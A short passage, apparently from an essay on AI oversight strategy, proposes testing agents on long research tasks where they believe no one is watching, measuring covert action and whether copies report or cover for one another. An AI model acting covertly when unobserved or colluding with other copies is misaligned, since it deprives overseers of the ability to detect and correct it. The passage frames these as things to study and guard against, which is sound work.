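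Better evidence would come from long research tasks in which agents had good reason to believe that nobody was watching. Developers could measure how often the agents acted covertly and how often other copies reported them. If covert action became more common with capability, or if copies began to cover for one another, waiting for a more capable seed would mean starting from a worse one. People would have to design and judge these tests without help from the candidate models, because at that stage no model has been shown to be trustworthy enough to evaluate another.
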